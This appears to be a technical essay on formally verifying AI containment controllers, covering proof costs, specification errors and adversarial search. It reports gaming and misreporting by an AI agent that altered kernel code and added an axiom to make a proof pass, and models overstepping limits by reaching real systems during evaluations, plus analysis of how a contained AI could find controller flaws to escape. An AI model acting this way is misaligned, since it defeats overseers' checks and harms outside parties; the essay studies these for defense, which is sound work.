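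Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how doubts about an argument limit the confidence that anyone can place in its conclusion. Let X be a failure of containment and A the statement that all the proof's assumptions hold. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

If the theorem rules out failure whenever its assumptions hold, the remaining risk is the chance that an assumption is wrong multiplied by the chance that a wrong assumption leads to failure. If those chances are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the total risk is 1 in 10,000. A longer proof or stricter logic reduces this risk only if it makes a wrong assumption less likely to occur or to cause failure.

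A risk of 1 in 10,000 over ten years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, close to the aviation target. That risk is a hundredth of the 1% budget for a single controller. If 1 in 1,000 is a fair estimate, a proof could therefore support a claim that would otherwise require hundreds of thousands of years of testing on one machine.

An estimate of the probability that a proof's assumptions all hold is hard to support. By the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods, an observer with no prior opinion would need to see 998 comparable proofs whose assumptions all held before expecting, with 99.9% probability, that the next proof's assumptions will hold. The existing record is much shorter and includes proofs whose assumptions failed. Engineers can improve the estimate by examining each assumption, but it will still depend on their judgment.

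The risk across 10,000 sites depends heavily on whether they share the doubtful assumption. If the doubt is about something they all share, such as the processor's design, the chance that it causes a failure anywhere is at most 1 in 1,000, which is the chance that the assumption is wrong. This is within the 1% budget. If each site has its own independent 1 in 10,000 risk, for example because a technician might connect the wrong device, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, far over the budget, even though every site runs the same proved code.

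## What does proof cost, and how far has AI cut the cost?

Among proofs written by people, the effort is best documented for seL4, a kernel close in size to the controller in the running example. In 2009, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, its 200,000-line proof would make a stack about half a meter high if printed.

### The price of seL4

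In *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, Klein counts about 25 person-years for the whole verification project, or $700 per line of code. That includes exploratory work, models the team never used, and tools that later projects could reuse. Only about 12 person-years went into verifying the kernel itself, or less than $350 per line. Klein estimates that the same team could verify a similar kernel in ten, maybe eight, person-years, for about $230 per line.

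Heiser's blog post *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) puts the total cost at less than $400 per line, including designing and writing the kernel but not the one-off tools. Klein's estimate is consistent with this once the work of building the kernel is added. Klein's numbers imply about $244,000 per person-year, and *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) puts the work of building seL4 at about two person-years. Adding those two years to Klein's 12 gives $392 per line.

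| Basis of the estimate | Per line | 10,000-line controller |
|---|---|---|
| Whole seL4 verification project, 25 person-years | $700 | $7 million |
| Design, code and proof, without the tools | Under $400 | Under $4 million |
| Proof of the kernel alone, 12 person-years | Under $350 | Under $3.5 million |
| Proof of a similar kernel by the same team | About $230 | $2.3 million |
| Conventional certification at a high level | $1,000 | $10 million |

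The last row is a rule of thumb for level 6 of the seven levels in the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security. At the high levels, developers must prove properties of the design but may use testing and inspection to connect the design to the code. seL4 therefore offered more assurance for less money, though Klein concedes that the comparison is "not entirely fair". Certification involves more than verification, and it mostly concerns security, while the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel does.

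Heiser also compares seL4 with Pistachio, an earlier microkernel that a similar university team built well but without any proof. Pistachio cost between a third and a half as much per line as seL4. For a controller installed at 10,000 sites, even $7 million comes to $700 per site. The price per line was therefore never the main obstacle to proving a controller of this size, but it was a much greater obstacle for the larger software around the controller and for any code that changes often.

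### Why effort grows faster than code

In Heiser's experience, verification effort grows roughly with the square of code size. One likely reason is that a proof depends on *invariants*, statements that must stay true as the system runs, such as "no program can write to the kernel's memory". Every operation has to preserve every invariant. A kernel with twice as many features may have twice as many operations and twice as many invariants, so there are four times as many combinations to prove.

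Whether effort grows in proportion to code length or with its square makes little difference for the controller. It is 15% longer than seL4, so growth with the square would raise each figure in the table for seL4 by about another 15%. The 2001 Linux kernel that Chou and colleagues examined had 1.6 million lines. If seL4 took 12 person-years, that kernel would take about 2,200 with proportional growth and about 400,000 with growth with the square. Klein considered full proofs of systems with millions of lines infeasible at the time. He expected application code to be easier to verify than a microkernel, because programmers can divide it into modules with clearer boundaries.

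Because effort per line grows with code size, small demonstrations make a verification method look more efficient than it would be on larger programs. Heiser's group developed Cogent, a programming language whose compiler produces a proof along with the C code. Verifying two file system operations, about 500 lines in total, took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. Heiser warned against reading too much into results from so little code. Taken literally, the square rule predicts only about 0.08 person-years per thousand lines for 500 lines of seL4-like code, so the difference in size could account for the whole reduction.

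### A kernel proved with AI agents

The closest AI-era counterpart to seL4 is a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proof of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes the work. The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. Claude agents wrote the proofs, and the project took 102 days from idea to finished theorem. The researchers paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, plus cloud computer rental.

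The subscriptions come to about 45 cents per line, excluding the labor of the two researchers, who typed 6,058 prompts totaling 160,000 words. If both worked full time for all 102 days, they put in 0.56 person-years. At the rate implied by Klein's figures, their labor would cost about $136,000 and bring the total to $21 per line. A 10,000-line controller would then cost about $210,000 if effort grew in proportion to size, or $310,000 if it grew with the square of size. These figures are roughly 11 to 33 times lower than the seL4 estimates.

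AI accounts for only part of the saving. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could start from an official model of the RISC-V processor and an established logic for parallel programs, whereas the seL4 team had to build many of its own tools. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also have more experience with verified operating systems than most teams. The fixed price of their subscriptions may be well below the cost of the computing that the agents used. Zeldovich also co-authored Anthropic's report on AI-written proofs, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

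The xv6 theorem covers eight processor cores running at once, the start-up code, the assembly code, address translation and devices that write directly to memory, all of which the original seL4 proof of 2009 left out. Unlike that proof, it also applies directly to the compiled kernel. While working on the theorem, the agents and researchers found 11 bugs in xv6. But the theorem does not cover confidentiality, so xv6 could meet it and still let one program obtain another's secret data.

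The finished proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel, compared with 23 for seL4. This ratio depends heavily on the tools and on who writes the proof, so the tenfold difference does not mean that xv6 was ten times harder or that its proof is ten times better. Software generated about a fifth of the lines. The agents also often spelled out each step of an argument where a human author would have called an automatic search, because the longer version is faster to check. An agent later translated the whole development from the proof system Rocq to Lean, which cut its length by about half.

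### The cost of changing the code

A proof covers one version of a program. The xv6 proof is especially sensitive to changes because it describes the exact bytes of the compiled kernel. Adding one line of C can move addresses throughout the kernel and break every proof that mentions them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human engineers would ever agree to repair the proofs after each recompilation.

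The agents made 26 such repairs during the project, needing a median of 35 minutes and two prompts from the researchers. The quickest repair took 2 minutes, and the slowest took 12.2 hours because the programmers had added a check that required a change to the specification. The 25 repairs for which records survive used less than 2% of the agents' working time. Updating the processor model was harder, and one such update took 10.9 hours.

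For a controller, restoring a proof quickly after a repair may matter more than the lower initial cost. Under Littlewood's cautious rule for testing, the count of failure-free hours restarts after every repair, so a controller that needs frequent updates never builds up a long record. Agents can restore a proof on the day of the repair, so an operator who learns of a flaw has less need to choose between running the flawed version and an unverified new one.

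Changing what a proof establishes is still slow. When the researchers strengthened a specification, they often had to revise many files that depended on it, and each attempt to check whether the new version was strong enough took about an hour. They also found it much easier to get agents to write new proofs than to reorganize old ones.

### Turning tests into theorems

xv6 is one program that two experts studied for months. Anthropic and the company Theorem wanted to verify many existing programs without writing a specification for each. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the results for the 239 entry points in 123 libraries mentioned earlier. The project took its specifications from *fuzzing*, a form of testing that runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any of them crashes it. Many open-source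 libraries already have a *fuzz harness*, a small program that feeds these inputs to the library. As Lim and colleagues describe it, the method has three steps.

1. Engineers compile the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V processors. The compiler adds checks that turn any invalid use of memory into a crash.
2. Software generates a theorem stating that this program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 megabytes.
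3. Claude writes a proof, and Rocq checks it. If Claude finds a real bug, it corrects the library and proves the theorem for the new version.

Claude could have made the theorem easy to prove by rewriting a library so that it did almost nothing. To discourage this, the team penalized corrections, rewarded proofs showing which inputs a correction affects, and audited every change.

The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), and a typical one has about 600,000. The work exposed hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, and fuzzing would be unlikely to find them. A few results showed more than the absence of crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions a proof that the Linux kernel's version of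 the zlib compression code follows its published standard.

Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls. Their example is a small library that reads data in chunks. Its harness opens a stream, makes a single read of up to 64 bytes and closes it, and a proof shows that this sequence never fails. But the library limits each read to the total length of the stream, not to what remains, so a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream gets 16 bytes from beyond the end. The proof is valid, but the library still has a serious bug that any legitimate user could trigger.

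A proof that covers only one sequence of requests would give a controller almost no protection, because the contained program decides which requests to send and in what order. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that turn their input into any sequence of calls a library's rules permit, and have published them for 29 libraries. Proofs about these harnesses are harder to write because they must cover sequences of any length and any state the library keeps between calls. The seL4 and xv6 proofs already cover arbitrary sequences of requests.

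### Closer to the software people run

The libraries in Anthropic's project normally run on x86 or Arm processors, not RISC-V. Zellic, a security company, worked on the x86 version of the problem with a partner called V12. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. The work began in mid-September, and Zellic published it on October 30.

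x86 programs are much harder to analyze, partly because the standard library on Linux, glibc, picks highly optimized routines to suit each processor. The routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the RISC-V library that Anthropic's project used. The version glibc chose on Zellic's machine has 316. The Zellic theorem assumes one particular processor model and a program that does only one thing at a time. It also allows the program to crash or get stuck during start-up. Once the program reaches its main part, however, it must end in a specified way.

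Google DeepMind verified some of the security of Signal, an encrypted messaging service, in four weeks. The company's AlphaProof Code agents wrote over three million lines of proof, according to its November 10 announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026). The accompanying paper gives about 6.5 million, EconoTimes reports in *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

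The agents' theorems apply to a small compiled program that uses Signal's code to set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages. The properties proved include confidentiality and authenticity, given standard assumptions about the underlying cryptography. The proofs don't cover key generation or the rest of Signal's library. As a check, the team put two old bugs back into test versions of the program, and machine-checked proofs showed that each bug violated a security theorem.

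Cryptographic code is a favorable case for proof because published standards often define exactly what it must compute. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) puts the cost of AI-written proofs for such code at a few dollars per line, with wide variation between algorithms and models. At that rate, proofs for the controller would cost tens of thousands of dollars. This estimate excludes the human work of specifying precisely what the controller must do, which would probably take more effort than for a standard algorithm.

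### What people still do

Agents were good at proving clearly stated claims about xv6 but poor at choosing the concepts to state them in. For the file system, they reasoned about individual disk blocks, and their specifications grew too long to handle. The agents could finish after Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them use files, directories and a directory tree instead. Several times, an agent added theorems for days without getting closer to a result, so the researchers discarded its work and started again with a more precise goal. A second and third agent could help by criticizing a plan before anyone carried it out.

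People also have to make sure that agents prove the right theorem. An agent that could not prove one xv6 function correct changed the kernel's code and added an *axiom*, a statement the proof checker accepts without proof. These changes hid a bug that the agent had not noticed. Rocq can list every axiom that a finished theorem relies on, so researchers can catch added axioms. Other problems are harder to spot. Late in the project, an agent mentioned that the theorem about recovery from power failures was worthless, because it assumed the disk was brand new after every restart. The agents had recorded this in a long document that the researchers had not read in full.

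If the checker is sound, no one needs to read 1.6 million lines of proof, but people still need to read the definitions that give the final theorem its meaning. For the xv6 theorem about what appears on the screen, these definitions come to 4,627 lines, not counting 21,212 lines for the processor model. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of security specifications and descriptions of machine instructions. A controller of 10,000 lines could therefore depend on trusted text longer than its own code. Much of that text describes the processor, so many projects can share it and the work of reviewing it.

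With AI, writing a proof now takes much less work than deciding what to prove. Lim and colleagues think that decision is now the bottleneck. They tried to automate part of it with agents that extract a library's rules from its code and documentation, but they still checked the resulting harnesses by hand.

### Proofs of software that isolates programs

Most of the AI-written proofs concern libraries that a contained system might use, not software that could contain it. An exception is the proof for xv6, a teaching kernel. Its theorem implies that no program can corrupt the kernel's memory. xv6 also has a sandbox for unverified programs, and the proof shows that a program inside it can change only files that were already open when it started. A controller has to give this kind of guarantee, but few people would run a valuable AI system on a teaching kernel. Confidentiality also remains unproved,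 which would matter if the system had access to secrets.

*Keel* (2026) describes a verified component for Linux. Linux allows users to load small programs, called BPF programs, into its kernel after an automatic check. The check rejects some safe programs because it can't establish that they are safe. One remedy is to supply such a program with a certificate that proves its safety. Keel checks these certificates for the kernel. Claude and Gemini helped its designers prove that it is logically sound, doesn't leak memory and finishes within a predictable time. A controller that refuses every program without acceptable evidence would need a checker like this. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the kernel, where a flaw could still let a program avoid the check.

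Amazon Web Services (AWS) has put a verified isolation layer into commercial use. Cloud providers run customers' programs in *virtual machines*, which behave like separate computers but share hardware. The software that manages them is a *hypervisor*. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, AWS moved the power to read or change customers' data into one small component, the isolation engine, which the rest of the hypervisor has to go through. This design closely follows Anderson's idea of a reference monitor. The isolation engine runs on all AWS machines that use the company's Graviton5 processor.

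AWS designed the engine for verification from the start. Its engineers proved that one virtual machine cannot read or alter another's private data, and that the operations they verified behave as specified and always finish. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) wrote that the models and proofs ran to about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and described the proof as covering all operations. The more recent account by Chong, Dockins and colleagues gives 330,000 lines and a narrower scope. The proof covers the main operations for managing virtual machines, but only some of the ways the engine handles memory faults, and it does not yet cover the management of plug-in devices or interrupts. It also assumes that the hardware and the compiler are correct.

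An AI company could run an agent in one of these virtual machines and have strong evidence that the agent cannot use the verified operations to read another customer's memory. The theorems don't cover which network connections the agent can open or what it can do with a password someone has given it. The company would still need a controller like the one in the running example to restrict these actions, and a proof for that controller.

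## Are the dangerous errors in the code or in the specification?

Proving the controller's code correct doesn't protect against an incomplete specification or a faulty installation. The value of a proof therefore depends partly on what share of dangerous failures comes from the code.

### Three kinds of error

A *coding error* makes the code do something the specification doesn't allow. A *specification error* is a difference between the specification and what people need. A *configuration error* is a wrong setting, permission or connection in a particular installation, and it can occur even if the code and the specification are both right.

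| Kind of error | Example in the running controller | Does a proof of the code rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | The specification bans all connections, but the programmers forgot the obsolete form of request | Yes |
| Specification | The specification bans connections but lets the program write to a folder that another program copies to the internet | No |
| Configuration | A technician leaves on a test setting that turns off the controller's checks | Only if it also covers the settings in use |

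Whether an error counts as a code error or a specification error depends on how the specification is written. If the specification had listed the banned requests one by one and left out the obsolete one, the code would have matched it, and the same escape would count as a specification error.

Even simple equipment can have specification errors. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control* describes an alarm meant to warn people when they lost their water supply for firefighting. The alarm measured pressure in the pipe, so when someone shut off the supply by mistake, trapped water kept the pressure up and the alarm did not sound. The alarm met its specification, which was to detect low pressure, but its designers needed it to detect whether water was available.

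### What studies of past failures found

In 1993, Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory analyzed software errors that engineers had found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of these, 209 were safety-related, 87 from Voyager and 122 from Galileo. According to the summary in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), about half of the safety-related errors were cases where the software had a required function but performed it incorrectly. Apart from faults in the connections between components, Lutz found that the main human mistake behind the errors was failing to recognize or understand a requirement. Nearly half of the safety-related errors with this cause involved a missing requirement. Errors that did not affect safety came more often from the design phase.

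The most familiar figures come from *Out of control* (2003), a booklet by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. It covers 34 incidents, some of them fatal, in which control systems failed. FM Link's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) gives the primary causes as percentages, which correspond to 15 incidents for inadequate specification (44%), 7 for changes after the system entered service (20%), 5 for design and implementation (15%), 5 for operation and maintenance (15%), and 2 for installation (6%). Even if perfect proofs had prevented all five design and implementation incidents, the other 29 would still have happened.

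Thirty-four incidents are too few to estimate the share of specification errors precisely. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 61%. HSE chose the incidents to show that people could have prevented obvious defects, so the sample was not random. The analysis also dates from 1995 and covers control systems in general, not only software, although HSE says its findings still apply.

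A later NASA study found a smaller share. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, classified 326 reports of unexpected behavior from tests of the Mars Exploration Rovers and the 189 most critical reports from seven other spacecraft after launch. Missing or misunderstood requirements contributed to 20% of the test reports and 13% of the flight reports. But many of the reports didn't lead to a software change. Of the 44 flight reports that did, 11 (a quarter) involved missing or incomplete requirements. Seven of those 11 arose from unusual events, such as a cloud of debris that temporarily blinded a spacecraft.

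The newest sample, also from NASA, is Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, which presents 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, most of them in aerospace. The assessors judged that additional code could have prevented 22 of the incidents (40%). They classed only ten as traditional programming errors and traced nine to configurable data. None came from a compiler, programming language or operating system. The software usually produced wrong output instead of stopping, and restarting it would have helped in only four cases. A supervisor that restarts a controller whenever it crashes would therefore protect against only a small part of the danger.

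One of the incidents shows how hard it is to write a complete specification. On their first overseas deployment in 2007, F-22 fighters lost navigation and communications when they crossed the international date line. Prokop questions whether anyone would have written a requirement about the date line, and suggests that a realistic test might have been a better way to find the problem. Trying to prove that the software never crashes at any longitude would also have found it. Attempts to prove some general theorems can therefore expose cases that nobody thought to specify.

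The share of failures that come from requirements ranges from about an eighth to nearly a half, depending on the sample and the definition. All of these studies looked mainly at machines that did not face deliberate attempts to defeat them, and none shows how often AI containment fails from each cause. They do show that errors in requirements cause enough dangerous failures that a proof of the code alone can't justify claiming a very low failure rate.

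Proof can also expose specification errors, as it did for seL4. The developers had to make several descriptions of the kernel agree, so a mistake in one could show up as a mismatch. But comparing the descriptions can't reveal a requirement that is missing from all of them.

### Accidents in which the software followed its instructions

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the aircraft met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time. On flights in October 2018 and March 2019, that sensor gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

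The program responded to the sensor reading largely as Boeing had designed it to. Boeing could have proved that the code met its requirements without preventing either crash. Prokop attributes the accidents to sensor input and missing code, not to a programming error, and counts them among the "unknown-unknowns", which nobody could reasonably have foreseen. That classification is hard to accept, because sensors often fail and Boeing's later correction compared the two the aircraft already had.

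NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander as it descended in December 1999. The lander probably failed because sensors in its legs briefly signaled a touchdown when the legs unfolded, high above the ground. The software would have stored that signal and shut down the engines about 40 meters above the surface. Tests had shown that the sensors could behave this way, but the requirements given to the programmers didn't include it. Lutz had found the same weakness in the older spacecraft, where poor communication between teams had caused the overwhelming majority of faults in the connections between components.

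A proof that the engines never shut down before landing would have needed an assumption about when the touchdown sensors send a signal. If engineers had assumed that a signal always means the lander is on the ground, the proof would have been valid but useless. A proof about a controller has a similar weakness if it assumes that every network connection passes through the controller.

People disagree about how to classify the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. About 40 seconds into the flight, the rocket veered off course and broke up. Its navigation software had failed to convert a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, because the number was larger than the maximum of 32,767. The navigation computer then shut down. The backup computer, which ran the same software, had just failed in the same way.

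Prokop counts the Ariane 5 failure as a programming error because the code that converted a number had no protection against values that were too large. The official inquiry blamed specification and design errors. The software came from the Ariane 4, whose flight path kept the number within range, and engineers had deliberately left out the protection to save processor time. The Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster, which pushed the number out of range.

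A proof that the conversion was safe would have had to assume a limit on that number. With the Ariane 4's limit, the proof would have succeeded, but it would not have applied to the Ariane 5. The decisive mistake was to reuse the code without checking whether the assumption still held, so the inquiry's classification fits better. A proved controller could fail in the same way if someone installs it on a newer operating system that accepts an additional kind of connection request.

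### A network connection that should not have existed

In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems because a configuration error had left the test machines connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were supposed to break into fictional companies' computers and had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access.

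Anthropic gave a fuller account in September, when it knew of four incidents involving four models and seven test runs. The earliest took place in January 2026, about six months before anyone noticed the open connection. Anthropic discovered the first three only because OpenAI had disclosed an escape by its own models, which prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 test records. That search missed the fourth. A later scan of 481 million records found no others of similar or worse severity.

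This could have happened without a programming mistake. Proving the isolation software correct would have helped only if the proof had also covered the network settings on those machines. A simple test would have been to try to reach an outside address from each machine before starting the models. Anthropic acknowledged in July that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem. The statement to the models that they had no internet access described the intended setup but did not enforce it.

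In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test machines had been isolated as intended, but once the configuration error let the models out, their behavior determined how much harm they did.

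Two other incidents that Anthropic mentions had different causes. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown software vulnerability. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during a UK AI Security Institute test, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given it access. No limit on connections failed, so a controller meant to prevent those actions would have needed a specification that covered what the model could do once connected.

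### What must a containment specification say?

Engineers can state the requirement "no network packet leaves this machine" precisely as a safety property, because they can list the parts of a computer that send packets (units of data sent over a network). A controller in charge of all those parts can enforce the requirement.

This requirement doesn't cover data that leaves on a memory stick or in text that a person reads and repeats. It also prevents the system from doing any work that needs a network. Engineers can add rules for each of these cases, but they could overlook something each time.

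"The system causes no harm" appears to cover everything, but nobody can check it without answering several other questions. The specification must define harm, decide whose harm counts and how far into the future, and say what would have happened otherwise. It also needs an acceptable level of risk, since almost any useful action could contribute to some harm. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. One way to write this is

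P(harm if the system acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest increase in risk that people will accept.

Both probabilities have to come from a model of the world. If ε is one in a million but the model's estimates can be wrong by one in a thousand, passing the check is little evidence that the action is safe. The comparison with doing nothing can also mislead. For a system that already runs a power grid, doing nothing might cause a blackout, so even a careless action could pass.

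Many practical requirements fall between these two. For example, a company could require an AI agent to send messages only to addresses on an approved list. Software can enforce this exactly, but people have to decide which addresses belong on the list, and the agent could still send a harmful message to an approved address.

### Can anyone specify safety in the physical world?

Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. They recognize that "don't drive humanity extinct" is much harder to specify, and they leave it for later. But a system could meet even the easier requirement and still admit an intruder with a stolen password, because the password is a valid credential.

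They would start with the equipment that could do the most damage, first nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, and then the chips that run advanced AI. Their proof-checking hardware would also control physical actions, such as a drone taking off. They call this arrangement a *provable contract*. Other contracts would govern changes to the rules, and the highest of them might encode basic human values. People would still write the specifications, with help from AI.

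In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Omohundro, set out a broader version of this approach in *Towards guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system will stay within the specification if the world behaves as the model predicts.

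Andrew Dickson objected that nobody can supply a world model good enough for the most serious threats. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules. A proof about how a new molecule affects people would therefore apply, at best, to a rough approximation of the human body.

Omohundro replied that physicists already know the fundamental laws behind everyday events, and that every branch of engineering has models and design rules based on them. This does not answer the objection, because knowing the laws is not enough to predict their consequences. Nobody can calculate from particle physics how a drug will affect a patient. Engineers rely on measurements and safety margins, which work best for things they have designed to be predictable.

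Omohundro's stronger reply is that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to prove things about whatever they find in the world. A machine that makes DNA, for example, could accept only sequences that a biosafety board had approved. The proof would then only have to show that the machine follows the list and that nobody can tamper with it. This is a weaker guarantee than the one proposed in the 2023 paper, under which AI systems would produce only biological designs that were provably safe for humans. The later proposal relies on the board's judgment of what is safe, which could be wrong.

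The same difficulty arises in software. Engineers can prove that a program resists a defined class of attacks, because the claim concerns only that program and its possible inputs. To prove that the program is no threat to anyone else, they would also need to model every system it might contact, and one of those systems might have an unknown flaw that an ordinary-looking request could trigger. The guaranteed-safe approach is therefore much more convincing for protecting particular machines than for showing that an AI system is harmless.

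The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has moved its Safeguarded AI program partly in this direction. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verifiable "gatekeepers". In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann explains that timely international agreement has become less likely, so ARIA now concentrates on making society more resilient. Because AI progressed faster than expected, it also moved £18 million from adapting AI models to building tools for modeling and proof. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where engineers can describe much of the relevant world exactly.

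ARIA still wants formal models of power grids, medical devices and other systems that combine software with physical processes. It also proposes monitoring these systems in operation to see whether observations match the models. This partly answers Dickson, because a mismatch can show that an assumption has failed while there is still time to switch to a backup. Monitoring doesn't help if the first sign of a mismatch is the disaster. ARIA expects that verification of some scientific models, where the causes are uncertain, may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

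### How people check a specification

Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend more on specifications and the assumptions around them. No proof can show that a specification matches what people want, because their wishes are not mathematical objects. People can still look for mistakes, most simply by having others read the specification.

A good reviewer asks about cases that the specification doesn't mention. In *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues ask whether the specification gives a response to every out-of-range value and to every expected input that fails to arrive. In the running example, these questions could lead to rules for malformed requests and for a data store that stops responding. But a check for out-of-range values would not reliably have exposed the problem with MCAS, because a broken sensor can send a wrong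 value that is within the normal range.

Reviewers may also share the author's assumptions, and the text can be very long. For example, the proofs of Signal's security by Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code rest on about 26,000 trusted lines. AI can help with the reading but also makes mistakes. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a study of AI-written program specifications in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones. Tolmach and Klaus write for Runtime Verification, a formal verification company, so they have a commercial interest in careful specification.

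Engineers can also check a specification by trying to prove that it has the consequences a correct one should have. For the controller, they might prove that adding a program never gives the existing ones more access, and that the controller eventually delivers every permitted read. If such a proof fails, the specification may contain an error. The seL4 team's proof of integrity was both a check of this kind and a security guarantee.

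A proof can also succeed for the wrong reason. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which an AI system had to translate a deliberately false step into formal mathematics: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 3² × 5 = 45. The system translated x as a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Any conclusion follows logically from an impossible condition, so the false statement became provable.

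Engineers can check for this mistake by finding at least one case that satisfies all of a theorem's conditions. For a controller, that case should be an ordinary run of the contained program, since otherwise the theorem might not apply to anything that happens in practice. In the proof of the xv6 teaching kernel, this check could have exposed the faulty assumption in the theorem about recovery from power failures, which was that every restart came with a brand-new disk.

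A specification can imply everything it should and still describe a different system. In a test that Tolmach and Klaus mention, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the code that keeps copies of the Etcd database in agreement. Claude produced essentially the model from the original research paper on the method the code uses. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across the leading AI models tested, such specifications scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code. Engineers can find some of these differences by running the formal model and the real program on the same inputs and comparing the results.

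A model can match the code and still omit something important. The original seL4 model omitted time, and proving theorems about which memory a program can read would not show that omission. Engineers notice that a consequence is missing only if somebody thinks to ask about it.

Another method is to put known bugs back, as the team that verified Signal's code did. For the controller, engineers could remove the check for the obsolete connection request and try the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the theorem doesn't rule out that escape. If it fails, the proof tool may just have been unable to handle the changed code. A proof that the altered controller breaks the requirement is much better evidence that the theorem rules out the escape.

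Suppose engineers restore 20 bugs and the specification rules out all of them. By the rule for track records used earlier, an observer who began with no opinion would put the probability that it rules out the next one at 21/22, or about 95%. This holds only if the next bug is of the same general kind. It may not be, because engineers can restore only bugs that somebody has already found, and some kinds are much easier to find than others.

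Operators can test configurations in a similar way. Before starting an AI system, they can open a network connection on an empty test machine and see whether their checks detect it. This would show whether the checks work for that kind of connection, but not whether the operators have thought of every kind.

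## What changes when the contained system looks for the flaws?

Most of the reliability figures above are for software whose flaws nobody was deliberately looking for. A capable AI system may look for flaws in its controller even if escape is not its goal, because the controller may keep it from achieving a goal that someone has given it.

### Random inputs and chosen inputs

For each possible input x, let p(x) be the share of all inputs that are x. Let f(x) be 1 if the software fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The chance that the software fails on the next input is then the sum over all inputs,

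Σ p(x) · f(x).

The software determines f, and whatever sends the inputs determines p. A failure-free test or a service record measures only the total, so the result holds only while p stays the same.

Suppose that the controller fails only on the forgotten connection request, and that ordinary programs send it once in a billion requests. At one request per second, the controller fails about once in 32 years. If a program sends a million random requests per second, each with the same chance of being the forgotten one, the controller fails after 17 minutes on average. A program that has worked out which request the programmers forgot will send it first, so p is 1 and the controller fails every time.

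A failure rate measured under random inputs does not apply when the contained system searches for flaws. The engineer needs to know the probability that the controller has a dangerous defect the system can reach, and that the system will find it. At the lowest defect density reported earlier, from the Mondex smart-card project, a 10,000-line controller has a 33% chance of containing at least one defect. If one defect in ten allows an escape, the chance of a dangerous one is about 4%. That is four times the 1% budget, even though the same defect might cause a failure only once in thousands of years under random inputs.

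Extra layers of protection also work differently against a system that searches for flaws. If two independent layers each fail on one random input in 10,000, both fail on one in 100 million. But if the system can study the layers separately, its search times add instead of multiplying. If each layer has a flaw that takes 1,000 hours to find, the system needs about 2,000 hours to get through both. A layer with no flaw still stops it completely, which is why Littlewood and Rushby's possibly perfect backup remains a good defense.

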